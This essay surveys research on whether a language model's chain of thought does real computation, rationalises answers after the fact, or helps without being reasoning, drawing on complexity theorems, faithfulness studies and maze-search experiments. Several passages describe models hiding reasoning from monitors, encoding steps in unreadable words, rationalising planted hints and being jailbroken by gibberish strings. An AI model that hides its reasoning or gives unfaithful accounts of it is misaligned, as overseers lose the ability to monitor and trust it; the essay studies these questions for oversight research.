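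The proof of the left side uses the chain literally as memory. The transformer writes a token for each step of the machine, recording the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. It never copies out the tape. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, the transformer adds up the recorded moves to get that position, finds the last time the machine was there, and reads the symbol the machine wrote then.

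*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proved that a transformer of constant size can solve basic mathematical tasks by writing derivations in ordinary mathematical notation. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proved that T written steps are enough to solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve. It also tested small networks on combining permutations, the general form of the cup problem. Writing steps greatly improved their accuracy, especially for networks with few layers.

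Not all of these results apply to models as built. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction needs an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified network. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof that ordinary attention is enough if the number of steps is unlimited. The working-memory view relies mainly on the upper limits on what a transformer can do, which hold with or without these idealisations.

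### The argument from necessity

The steps in a chain of thought can serve as *computation*, where the answer depends on results they carry, or as *rationalisation*, where they justify an answer the model would have reached anyway. The text can look the same in both cases, so proponents of the working-memory view look for problems that the model couldn't answer correctly without the steps.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue for this view from the network's structure. A result from a high layer can get back to a low one only as a written token, so any long enough series of dependent steps must pass through the text at some point. If a model reliably solves a problem that needs such a series, its chain of thought must contain information the model used.

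Attention reads internal vectors at earlier positions, but the tokens up to each position determine those vectors. A single pass over the finished text would recompute them all with the same fixed number of layers, so they can't extend a series of steps beyond what the tokens allow.

The theorems describe what an ideal network could express, but the limits they prove also apply to trained networks. If no setting of the weights lets a network solve a problem in one pass, no training method can find one. He and colleagues built on this to prove results about every transformer, however it is trained. They define the *ceiling* of a task as the best accuracy that any circuit of a given fixed depth and polynomial size can reach. If a model beats the ceiling with its chain of thought, replacing the chain with text that doesn't depend on what the model wrote, such as a row of dots, must lower its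 accuracy to the ceiling or below.

They also proved a limit on how closely a shallow program can imitate the chain. If such a program writes imitation chains for the model to read, they must differ from the real chains, on a scale from 0 to 1, by at least as much as the model's accuracy exceeds the ceiling. If the model is always right and the ceiling is close to zero, the two sets of chains can hardly overlap.

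The limit on models that skip the steps would matter little if they failed on only a few awkward cases. He and colleagues rule that out for a close relative of the cup problem. They start with any series of rearrangements g₁, g₂, …, gₙ, whose combined result is y. They pick random rearrangements h₀, h₁, …, hₙ and replace each gᵢ with hᵢ₋₁⁻¹gᵢhᵢ, where h⁻¹ undoes h. The inner h's cancel in the product, leaving h₀⁻¹yhₙ, so anyone who knows h₀ and hₙ can recover y. But the new series is completely random. If a shallow circuit did noticeably better than chance on random series, one could therefore solve any series by running the circuit on many randomized versions of it. So if no shallow circuit can solve every series, none does much better than guessing on long random ones.

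He and colleagues trained small transformers on this problem. Each item in the series was one of the 60 rearrangements of five things that take an even number of swaps, so a guess had a 1 in 60 chance (0.0167) of being right. (With all 120 rearrangements, a model could rule out half the answers by tracking whether the total number of swaps was odd or even.) Networks that wrote the combined rearrangement so far after each item got every series right, up to a length of 128 items. When they replaced these written steps with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 0.0148 and 0.0188.

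The result also held for networks trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer. On series of 32 items, they scored between 0.709 and 0.804 with their chains and at most about 0.019 without them. The networks had to write useful steps to solve this problem, even though the reward did not depend on those steps.

### The unproved part

Nobody has proved that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) says the separation is widely believed but remains a fundamental open problem. He et al. still listed it as open in September 2026 and called it the only unproved assumption in their work. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, theorists can't even rule out that TC⁰ contains all of P. If it did, one pass could in principle solve everything that polynomially many written steps can.

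Wide belief in a conjecture is a weaker reason to rely on it than it used to be. AI systems have recently settled several old questions in complexity theory, and some of the answers were unexpected. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long certain search problems must take. In November 2026 both companies also proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, as theorists expected. Neither result decides whether TC⁰ equals NC¹.

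Part of the argument doesn't depend on an unproved assumption. If the network stores each number with a fixed number of bits, however long the text, one pass can only solve problems in AC⁰, which is TC⁰ without the majority gates. Theorists proved in the 1980s that AC⁰ circuits can't tell whether a long string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. A transformer can do this easily if it writes down after each bit whether the count of 1s so far is odd or even, so written steps add power in this case.

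Real hardware uses a fixed number of bits, but Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that fixed precision prevents a network from spreading its attention evenly over longer and longer texts and makes the model less useful for comparing designs. Real texts also have a maximum length, so neither idealisation fits exactly.

### How close trained models come to the limit

The theorems concern inputs that keep growing while the network stays the same, so we can't use them to determine the length at which a particular network fails. Pairing takes only ten rounds for 1,024 swaps, and Qwen3-235B has 94 layers. In principle, a network that deep could follow thousands of swaps in one pass if training gave it the right weights.

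He and colleagues measured the limit in their small networks. They trained the networks without a chain but gave them the correct running result at every position, then checked how far along a series each network stayed correct.

| Layers | Items followed in one pass |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 8 |
| 4 | about 30 |
| 8 | about 110 |

Doubling the number of layers almost quadrupled the number of items. A deep network trained on exactly that task may therefore not need a chain of thought, even for quite long problems.

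Most models get no such training, and they can need written steps well before they reach the limit of their depth. He and colleagues gave Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters the same problem in words. The prompt described an object with 60 possible orientations, listed a series of rotations, and included a table of what each rotation did. With its full chain of thought, Qwen3-32B named the right final orientation 62% of the time after four rotations and 29% after eight. With no chain, or with filler in its place, no model got above 3% for any number of rotations.

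No theorem implies that a large network must fail at four rotations, and a two-layer network trained on the task managed about eight items. Without written steps, the Qwen3 models also did just as badly on two easier versions of the problem, which shallow circuits can solve at any length. So the models depended on written steps because of what they had learned, and the depth limit contributed little.

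A model may need written steps for anything it hasn't learned to do internally, so the working-memory view extends to many problems that the theorems don't reach. But more training or a newer model could remove this kind of need, though not a limit on depth. Qwen3 dates from 2025, and the later models that multiply four-digit numbers without steps show how quickly the need can disappear.

Theorems about what written steps make possible are even less informative about trained models, since they only prove that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. In one experiment, He and colleagues trained networks to write only every second, fourth or later running result, so that each pass had to combine several items. None of the networks did better than guessing. He and colleagues take this as evidence that a chain must grow with the input, but a chain that records every second result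 does grow with it. Limited depth doesn't explain the failure either, since four-layer networks could follow about 30 items in one pass. A more likely explanation is that the networks couldn't learn the task from that kind of chain.

### Useful text and readable text

Even if the argument succeeds for some problem and some model, so that the chain must carry the intermediate results, people might not be able to read them. Five cups have 120 possible arrangements, and a model could assign a word to each, writing "lamp" for BECDA and "river" for CEBDA. The answer would still depend on the chain, but a reader would see a list of unrelated words. He and colleagues state that their theorems don't require the chain to be readable or faithful.

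Korbak and colleagues acknowledge this too. They believe people can usually understand the chains of current models because models first learn from huge amounts of human writing, which gives them a strong tendency to use words the way people do. This reason has nothing to do with depth. Feng and colleagues' proof helps a little by showing that ordinary mathematical notation can carry the results. Neither point guarantees that a model will keep to ordinary usage once a developer trains it for correct answers alone.

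A readable chain can also leave out something that influenced the answer. If a user remarks that cup C probably ends up in the middle, the model might track every swap correctly but change the final line to agree. The arrangements it wrote were still real working, and it may have needed them to place the other four cups. But the remark could change the answer in a single pass without appearing in the text. The argument from necessity doesn't rule this out, because it covers results that need many successive steps and a bias toward the user's guess needs very few. Korbak and colleagues warn of a more serious case, in which a model's visible reasoning looks harmless while the incriminating part stays hidden.

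The argument also depends on tokens being the only route from the top of the network back to the bottom. Some experimental models feed an internal vector into the next pass instead of a token. The theorems of He and colleagues apply to these models too, so long problems still take many passes, but the intermediate results are passed along as numbers that nobody can read directly. Filler tokens let a network do more work in parallel, but they don't provide an extra route, because their content is fixed in advance and can't carry a result from one pass to the next.

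Finally, many questions people ask a model don't need a long series of steps. Korbak and colleagues distinguish the *necessity* of thinking out loud from the *propensity* to do it. A model trained to reason at length will often write a page of working for a problem it could solve in one pass. Korbak and colleagues also expect fewer problems to require written steps as models get better at reasoning internally. When a model can do without the steps, the argument from necessity gives us no reason to think it used them.

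## The view that written steps are after-the-fact explanations

When a model can solve a problem without writing anything down, its written steps may only justify an answer it would have given anyway. Barez and colleagues make the fullest case that this happens often enough to matter. They argue that a chain of thought on its own is poor evidence of how a model reached its answer, though they don't claim that every chain is false. In their view, anyone who wants to use one as an explanation has to check it by other means.

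### Four criteria and a triangle

Their example of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm shows what each of their four criteria requires. Asked for the perimeter, a model typically writes that 5² + 12² = 169, that the square root of 169 is 13, and that 5 + 12 + 13 = 30. Every line is correct, but the lines may still not be a faithful account of how the model reached its answer.

*Causal relevance* requires each step in an explanation to affect the answer. Suppose someone changes "the third side is 13" to "the third side is not 13", and the model still answers 30. The step made no difference, so it doesn't belong in the explanation.

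*Causal dependence* requires the answer to come from the steps. Suppose the prompt contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". The model may work through Pythagoras' theorem as before, then copy the false line at the end and answer 32. The answer then came from the prompt, even though the steps look like the reason for it.

*Completeness* means that the steps disclose every critical cause. Here the model would have to mention the line in the prompt.

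*Soundness* means that the reasoning is valid, so a step like 5 + 12 + 13 = 32 fails it. Barez and colleagues relax this criterion but still call all four criteria jointly necessary. It is better to leave soundness out, because an accurate account of bad reasoning would fail it.

The false line also shows why one test is not enough. Once the model has copied the line into its working, editing the copy might well change the answer. An experimenter who only edited steps could conclude that the working was genuine and miss the prompt's influence.

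### Three kinds of failure

Barez and colleagues sort the known failures by the criteria they break.

| Failure | Criteria broken | How to detect it | What a reader may still conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationalising a cue | relevance, dependence, completeness | change the cue and see whether the answer changes | very little, since the steps describe a decision process that was not the real one |
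| Silently correcting an error | relevance, completeness, soundness | look for contradictions in the text | the answer is right, but the route to it may be wrong |
| Taking a hidden shortcut | completeness | examine the network's internal activity | the steps may be true as far as they go, if other evidence supports them |

Proponents of this view cite a case in which researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4, but a trace of its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4. Much of the evidence that models rationalise cues in this way comes from planted hints. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) objects that an account that leaves out a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful.

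Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, found rationalisation without planting anything in the prompts. They asked models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether the Ajay River is south of Salar de Arizaro, and the reverse. The river is in India and the salt flat is in Argentina, so the correct answers are no and yes. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the first question 198 times out of 200 and to the second 126 times. In their example, its response to the first question compared hemispheres, but its response to the second claimed that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

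A pair counted as unfaithful if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general tendency to answer yes or no on that type of question. The share of unfaithful pairs was 13.5% for GPT-4o mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. In a median of 18% of the unfaithful pairs, the model used the same facts for both questions and changed only its argument, so those cases can't be explained by different wording making it recall different facts. The failure is real, but it was already rare in the reasoning models of early 2025.

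In one example of silent error correction, a model writes 16 for a triangle's third side and then uses 13 without noting the change. Barez and colleagues infer that it computed 13 outside the written steps. That computation could be very small. If 169 is already in the text, a later pass can read it and take the square root again, so the answer would still depend on the written steps. Barez and colleagues accept that an answer can depend causally on the written steps even when the model silently corrects an error in them.

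They also write that such errors are frequent in multi-step mathematics, and cite Arcuschin and colleagues. The 2026 version of that paper doesn't support this. Arcuschin and colleagues had five models without extended thinking solve about 23,000 mathematics and physics problems, and used another model to look for mistakes that a later step silently fixed. It flagged between 0% and 2.14% of the correct answers, depending on the model and the test. Arcuschin and colleagues attribute even these to likely contamination, meaning that the models had probably seen the problems in training. In one of their examples, the fix isn't silent, since DeepSeek V3 gets −60 for the price of a banana, then writes that the problem must contain a mistake and that it will continue with 60.

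A remembered answer with invented working would still be unfaithful, but we should expect it mainly on familiar problems.

Silent correction is far more common when researchers insert the error. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) checked by hand that each inserted error would change the answer if carried forward, and recorded whether the model named the error when it recovered. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), R1 models gave the right answer to school-level word problems in 55% to 78% of cases while the error stayed in their reasoning, and openly corrected it in fewer than 6%. In the silent cases, the models may have noticed the error internally, remembered the answer, or ignored the reasoning and solved the problem again. Under each explanation, the wrong step did not decide the answer, but these rates don't measure how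 often models silently correct their own mistakes.

A mistake followed by a right answer can also be harmless. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 chains of thought that followed this pattern. Eight of the errors were in exploratory work or were openly corrected, seven were in side remarks, and seven were calculation errors that could not affect the conclusion. Only two chains lacked a valid argument for the answer.

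A model may take a hidden shortcut, such as recalling an answer or a pattern, and then write out a method it didn't use. Barez and colleagues cite Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition of 36 and 59 as an example, but Haiku gave its explanation after answering, so the explanation was not a chain of thought.

They also cite solutions to problems from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates. One problem asks for which positive integers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has solutions in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, tried one set of numbers for n = 2, which failed, then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every n from 2 up. It gave the correct answer, n = 1. In a separate conversation, the same model judged this step invalid. Arcuschin and colleagues found similar leaps on the 2024 exam, which came out after the models' training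 data ended, so memorization can't explain all of them. But a mathematician can see the gap in the proof, and the gap would look the same whether the model guessed correctly or used a method it didn't write down.

### Why the failures might be expected

One reason is that a network does many things at once. To divide 24 by 3, it may simultaneously recall the answer, recognise 24 from the eight times table and carry out the division. A sentence can describe only one of these processes. Barez and colleagues therefore expect a chain of thought to leave out important causes, although they note that the evidence comes mostly from small models.

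Parallel routes to an answer can also make a step look useless. In one example, someone deletes "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's working, sees that the model still gives 12 as the square root of 144, and concludes that the step had little causal effect. But the model might have used the step while it was there and switched to another route after it was deleted.

This argument is about what happens within a forward pass. It gives good reason to doubt a model's account of how it got 3,760 from 47 × 80, but much less reason to doubt that the model used 3,760 in the next step. If a series of dependent steps is long enough, the model has to use what it wrote.

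Training also contributes to the problem, because people who rate explanations can't see the model's computation and can only reward what convinces them. Barez and colleagues cite an attempt to train models not to give inconsistent explanations, which only partly succeeded. On complex problems, the models often went back to plausible but untrue explanations.

### The comparison with people

People also give wrong accounts of their own reasons. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by to judge the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, virtually everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

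They also describe a 1931 experiment in which people had to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. Many were stuck until the experimenter casually set one cord swinging, and then they thought of making a pendulum. Fewer than a third later mentioned the hint. Some people had first seen a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them said this was the hint that had helped.

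Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain what influenced them by drawing on general ideas about causes. Their best evidence is that outsiders give the same answers. In one study, people read a job application and reported what had affected how much they liked the applicant. Their reports correlated at 0.89 with the guesses of people who had never seen the application, but at −0.31 with the real effects. Both groups were accurate about what affected ratings of the applicant's intelligence, probably because everyone knows what is supposed to count as a sign of it. A model trained on human explanations could produce a plausible one in much the same way.

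The experiments have weaknesses, some of which Nisbett and Wilson point out. The shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and the studies don't prove that people can never report accurately. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking study tested whether people knew what had caused their decision, not whether they could observe themselves making it.

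For chains of thought, the timing of the report matters more. Ericsson and Simon's *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) distinguishes thinking aloud during a task from explaining it afterwards, and most of Nisbett and Wilson's evidence concerns explanations given afterwards. In a card-sorting experiment it cites, people stated their sorting rule on each trial, and put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. The stocking interviews resemble asking a model to explain an answer it has already given, whereas a chain of thought is closer to thinking aloud, at least when the model hasn't already settled on an answer.

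Nisbett and Wilson also noticed that people confuse intermediate results with the process that produced them. An acquaintance explained that he had remembered his mother's maiden name by first thinking of his uncle's surname, but that doesn't explain how he remembered the surname. A model's written steps are also mostly intermediate results. "5² + 12² = 169" can accurately record a number the model went on to use without showing how the network squared 12.

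Models' self-reports are not always so poor, either. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) reports that models trained to give particular weights to the features of, for example, two flats could then describe those weights. The same models before training served as a control, like Nisbett and Wilson's outsiders, to check that the answers were not just common sense.

Barez and colleagues argue that it is fair to expect models to report their reasons accurately even if people do not. They say that in critical fields we can check a person's account against documents, that training can teach a model to hide its aims, and that researchers may inspect a network in ways they may not inspect a person.

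### A thousand papers

Barez and colleagues studied how often researchers treat chains of thought as explanations. They collected the 1,000 most recent papers, up to June 2025, that mentioned chain-of-thought in their abstracts and were at least eight pages long. They then used GPT-4o to grade each paper from excerpts on a five-level scale, from making no claim about interpretability to relying on the chain for safety. GPT-4o placed 21.7% of the papers in the top two levels, where a method or safety argument would fail if the chains were unfaithful. Another 15.2% presented chains to readers as explanations but did not rely on them.

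The grading was rough. One researcher graded 100 of the papers without seeing GPT-4o's labels, and the two agreed to within one level on 80. In ten cases, GPT-4o chose one of the top two levels and the researcher chose one of the bottom two. If that sample is typical, a human grader would exclude nearly half of the 21.7%, though any papers GPT-4o wrongly left out would offset that drop. Most of these ten papers used chains inside a method, for instance as a training signal, without claiming that the chains explained anything.

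The shares were higher in medicine (14 of 35 papers, or 40%) and autonomous systems (14 of 37, or 38%), and about average in law and finance (3 of 13, or 23%). Barez and colleagues checked these groups more carefully, but the samples are small. The 95% confidence interval for medicine runs from about 26% to 56%. The figures also depend heavily on the grading: in the July 2025 version of the count, Barez and colleagues reported 17 of 27 papers on autonomous systems, or 63%. The count suggests that many researchers rely on chains as explanations, but it doesn't show how many of those chains were unfaithful.

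### What the critics still grant

Barez and colleagues want people to keep using chains of thought for communication and monitoring. A textbook explanation can help a doctor check a model's diagnosis even if the model reached the diagnosis by matching the patient to similar cases in its training data, though the explanation could also hide a systematic error. Someone monitoring a model for bad intentions needs only enough signs of them in the text, not a full account of the model's computation. Barez and colleagues also accept that the written steps may be part of the computation on complex tasks, and they suggest judging faithfulness task by task. Arcuschin and colleagues add that a chain of thought is more useful for finding reasons to distrust an answer than for certifying that the answer is right.

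## The view that intermediate text helps without being reasoning

Kambhampati and colleagues agree that models solve more problems when they write something before the answer, but they want people to stop treating this text as reasoning. Training usually rewards only the final answer, so nothing requires the text to mean what a reader takes it to mean. Their view goes further than calling a chain of thought an after-the-fact explanation, which still treats it as an account of some reasoning, even if an untrue one.

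### What the argument claims

Intermediate text often reads like a person's scratch work, with phrases such as "hmm" and "wait a minute", because the model first learned from human writing. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that these phrases may only imitate human habits, and that readers who recognise them assume the rest of the text is sound.

They prefer the term *derivational trace*, which applies to a person's working, a search program's log and the text a language model writes before its answer. "Chain of thought" and "reasoning trace" imply that the text resembles the steps a person would take, which they think nobody has established. Their argument covers only the unedited text, not the summaries that companies show to users.

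Kambhampati and colleagues take as an example the "aha moment" in DeepSeek's R1 paper, a passage in which the model stopped and wrote that it was having one. DeepSeek presented the passage as one of the most striking results of the model's training. A person says "aha" because something has just changed in their mind. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that a model has no such inner state to change. That goes too far, given that the model produces internal vectors that later passes can use. Still, the word "aha" is not evidence of an internal change, and only experiments can show whether such passages coincide with one.

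Kambhampati and colleagues exempt any tool call from these doubts because something outside the model has to be able to interpret it, as with ReAct's search commands. They add that a tool call may be impossible to undo.

To explain how text could help without being reasoning, they offer a hypothesis that they call speculative. Let T be a task and A some text added to the prompt. Then A is useful if

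P(the model solves T, given T + A) > P(the model solves T, given T alone)

Training could teach a model to produce a suitable A for each task, and A could satisfy the inequality without making sense to anyone. People have found strings of gibberish that get models to ignore their safety training, so text that is meaningless to a reader can strongly affect what a model writes next. But a sound derivation would also satisfy the inequality, so the hypothesis about what training selects for doesn't settle which kind of text a model will learn to produce.

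Kambhampati and colleagues cite a study by their own group in which smaller models learned most from R1's long traces, though human readers rated those traces lowest for interpretability. In another of the group's studies, people who couldn't check a model's answers were more likely to accept wrong ones if they also saw a trace or a summary of it.

Although they call for dropping the word "reasoning", they accept that a trace may sometimes mean what it appears to mean. They argue that this could be a coincidence of the training data, and that users can't rely on it.

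### Checking a search through a maze

It is hard to prove whether pages of ordinary English amount to valid reasoning. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues therefore trained networks to write traces in which every line has an exact meaning. Most of these researchers also worked on the position paper with Kambhampati.

The task was to find a path through a 30 × 30 grid, and the traces came from A\*, a standard search algorithm. A\* keeps an open list of cells it has found but not yet explored, and a closed list of cells it has explored. For each cell n it calculates

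f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the number of steps from the start and h(n) is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. It repeatedly closes the open cell with the lowest f and adds that cell's free neighbours to the open list.

Suppose the start is at (1, 3), the goal is at (2, 5), and the only other free cells are (1, 4), (1, 5) and (2, 3). A trace could then read as follows, with g and h as the last two numbers on each line:

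```
create 1 3 c0 c3
close  1 3 c0 c3
create 1 4 c1 c2
create 2 3 c1 c2
close  1 4 c1 c2
create 1 5 c2 c1
close  1 5 c2 c1
create 2 5 c3 c0
close  2 5 c3 c0
```

The path is (1, 3), (1, 4), (1, 5), (2, 5). A checking program replays the trace line by line, keeping its own two lists. It rejects a trace that contains a malformed line, enters a wall, adds a cell that isn't next to the one just closed, or closes a cell that isn't on the open list. It also rejects a trace that never closes the goal or that leads to a different path from the model's answer.

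Valmeekam and colleagues trained networks of about 380 million parameters from scratch, each on 500,000 mazes with correct traces. One network learned from mazes without loops and another from grids with randomly placed walls.

| Training mazes | Test mazes | Right paths | Share of right paths that followed a valid trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| no loops | no loops | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| no loops | long corridors | 54.0% | 92.0% |
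| random walls | random walls | 56.2% | 81.1% |
| random walls | no loops | 40.8% | 89.0% |

The link between correct paths and valid traces weakened on harder problems. In a separate experiment with 50,000 training mazes, 87.9% of correct paths came after valid traces when the test mazes were about as hard as the training mazes. On the hardest mazes, the network found a correct path only 16.2% of the time, and 51.8% of those paths came after a valid trace.

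Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that a right answer is weak evidence that the trace before it was valid. That is too strong for the first network, since nearly all its right answers on familiar mazes followed valid traces. When their figures for five types of maze are combined, the network trained on loop-free mazes also gave the right path after only about 3% of its invalid traces, though many of those traces were malformed, so the network may have broken down altogether. In *Beyond A\** (2024), the earlier work they built on, networks reproduced entire traces, thousands of tokens long, without one wrong token on more than 90% of test mazes.

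Their results after reinforcement learning are better evidence. They trained both networks further with the method DeepSeek used for R1. On mazes with random walls, the second network's accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct paths that followed a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Across the five types of maze, the share of its invalid traces that led to a correct path rose from about 10% to about 53%. The first network's traces on familiar mazes stayed as valid as before, so this kind of training doesn't always weaken the link between valid traces and correct paths. But it did in the second network, and developers train reasoning models in much the same way.

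The length of a trace did not reliably show how hard a maze was, either. The rank correlation between the length of the first network's traces and the length of A\*'s searches was 0.98 on loop-free mazes but 0.02 on mazes with random walls. The network solved five of 100 easy grids whose start and goal lay in open space, and on many of the others it kept writing until it reached its 32,000-token limit.

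### Traces from the wrong maze

A search trace with a few mistakes might still help a network find the path, so Valmeekam and colleagues removed any connection between trace and problem. They shuffled the training data so that each maze kept its own correct path but came with a trace from another maze.

| Training and test mazes | Path only | Correct trace, then path | Trace from another maze, then path |
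|---|---|---|---|
| no loops | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| random walls | not reported | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| trained on random walls, tested on caves | not reported | 62.1% | 95.4% |

The networks trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid one. They usually began by exploring a cell that wasn't the start, and continued as if searching a different maze. Yet they found more paths than the networks trained on correct traces, and reinforcement learning raised their accuracy to 99.5% on loop-free mazes and 98.5% on random walls. When the experimenters repeated the random-wall comparison with different starting weights, the networks trained on swapped traces again scored higher, 86.8% to 64.9%.

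This is the clearest case of intermediate text that accompanies better answers but doesn't mean what it appears to mean. It doesn't show that the networks trained on correct traces ignored them. Valmeekam and colleagues also swapped only some of the traces in a smaller training set. Accuracy on loop-free mazes was 64.7% with a quarter swapped, 61.8% with half and 60.0% with three quarters, but it recovered when they swapped all of them. They infer that accuracy depends on a consistent pattern in the training data, regardless of what the pattern means.

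The same dip would appear if a network could learn either to use its trace or to ignore it, and a mixture of good and useless traces made both harder to learn. A network that relied on its trace would then do badly on unfamiliar mazes, where its searches go wrong, while one that ignored its trace would not be harmed by those errors. This would explain why swapped traces had their largest advantage on random walls and caves, where the other network's searches were least reliable. Accuracy scores alone can't show which explanation is right.

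The networks that wrote only the path may have scored very low more because of how they were trained than because they needed to write more. *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction* (2024) reports that a small network reached 85.5% on 30 × 30 mazes without search traces, after training on an objective other than the usual next-token prediction. A network nearly twice its size, trained in the usual way, reached 13.3%. So traces may partly make up for a training method that suits mazes badly.

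Swapped traces also lost their advantage in a larger model, Qwen3-8B, which had already learned from ordinary text. Valmeekam and colleagues trained it on 50,000 loop-free mazes, with the traces written in English sentences.

| Test mazes | Path only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| no loops | 99.7% | 100.0% | 98.0% |
| long corridors | 78.2% | 99.3% | 76.6% |
| caves | 61.5% | 53.4% | 38.1% |
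| random walls | 0.2% | 6.0% | 0.7% |

They read these results as broadly consistent with the earlier ones, because the model did far better after training on swapped traces than before any maze training, when it solved 1.3% of loop-free mazes. But training on paths alone helped at least as much as training on swapped traces on every maze type except random walls, where the model failed almost completely after either kind of training. Correct traces led to better results than swapped ones throughout, so the content of the traces did matter for this model, at least on some mazes.

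Other pretrained models have given the opposite result. Kambhampati and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models to answer questions that split into checkable parts. Models that learned from wrong intermediate steps and correct answers outperformed those that learned from correct steps. The content of a trace can therefore matter a lot or very little, depending on the model and the task.

### New combinations of familiar steps

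If models only imitate the form of reasoning, their written steps should fail on problems that differ from their training data. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, tested this by training networks from scratch, so the researchers knew exactly what data each network had been trained on.

The problems apply two operations to a short string of letters. *Rotate* moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and *shift* moves the first letter to the end. Rotating APPL gives NCCY, and shifting that gives CCYN. The network writes the intermediate string as its working and the final string as its answer.

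A network solved every problem that used a pair of operations it had practised. When it had practised three of the four possible pairs, it solved 0.01% of the problems that used the fourth. On "rotate, then rotate", for example, it always wrote the correct intermediate string but almost always gave a wrong final answer. Zhao and colleagues explain that it fell back on the most similar pair it knew, "rotate, then shift". Given APPL, it would write NCCY and then CCYN, when a second rotation should have restored APPL.

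In another test, a network trained only on "rotate, then shift" was given "shift, then rotate". The order doesn't affect the result, so the network got every answer right, but none of its intermediate strings was the one the instructed order would produce. Zhao and colleagues call this unfaithful reasoning. That description is doubtful, because shifting NCCY does give CCYN. The working may be a true account of what the network did, even though it wasn't what the problem asked for. When the order did matter, as with a shift and a reversal, the network got both the steps and the answer wrong.

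Changes in length and format also caused failures. Networks trained on four-letter strings got no strings of two, three, five or six letters right, and tended to add or drop letters to get back to four. Zhao and colleagues also trained two pretrained models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on problems with two operations. Both scored 100% on two operations, 0% on one, and at most 0.26% on three. Inserting, deleting or replacing tokens in 5% of the prompt cut their accuracy from 100% to 32.3% and 10.0%. Some of those changes affect letters that the answer depends on, so format alone doesn't explain the drop.

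Zhao and colleagues support their explanation with a theorem. Let Δ measure how far the test problems differ from the training problems, from 0 (same distribution) to 1 (no overlap), let B be the largest possible error on one problem, and let n be the number of training examples. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + B√(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

The bound allows more errors as Δ grows, but doesn't imply that they will occur. When Δ reaches ½, the middle term alone equals B, which is already the largest possible error. When a network faces a pair of operations absent from its training, Δ is 1, so the theorem allows any error from zero to B. The theorem also applies to learning in general and includes nothing specific to written reasoning, so the argument has to rest on the experiments.

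The narrow training limits what these experiments show. Training only on four-letter strings gives a network no evidence that length can vary. When the researchers grouped the training text so that lengths did vary, the network handled new lengths better. Further training also quickly fixed the failure on a new pair of operations when about 0.015% of the examples used that pair. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign of how much models depend on patterns in their training data, but it would also fit a network that had learned both operations and lacked only practice in combining them. They acknowledge that their artificial problems may miss much of the variety of ordinary language, and that they can't measure Δ for commercial models because the training data is secret.

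### Useful text need not be valid

The maze checker marks a trace of thousands of tokens as invalid if a single line is badly formed, even if the rest contains a correct search that the network used to find its path. People's notes often contain similar slips and still help them. An invalid trace is therefore weak evidence that the text didn't help the network find the path. This argument doesn't apply to the swapped traces, which contain no search of the right maze.

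It is also hard to generalize from maze networks to commercial reasoning models. The maze networks had a vocabulary of 944 tokens and were never trained on sentences. In their training data, the letters and numbers of a trace were used only in traces. They therefore never acquired the tendency to use words as people do, which Korbak and colleagues expect models to learn from human writing. Kambhampati and colleagues expect this tendency to fade as developers train models harder on final answers alone, just as trace validity fell in one maze network trained this way.

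### What the proofs of 2026 add

In October and November 2026, AI models proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to settle for decades. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced proofs of the local smoothing and Kakeya conjectures. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude and published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day.

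Nobody had written these proofs before, so the models can't have copied them. Even if each step resembled something in the training data, a proof of an open conjecture requires a vast number of new combinations, and the letter-shifting networks failed at new combinations of two operations they had learned well. So the best models of late 2026 are not confined in the way Zhao and colleagues' networks were.

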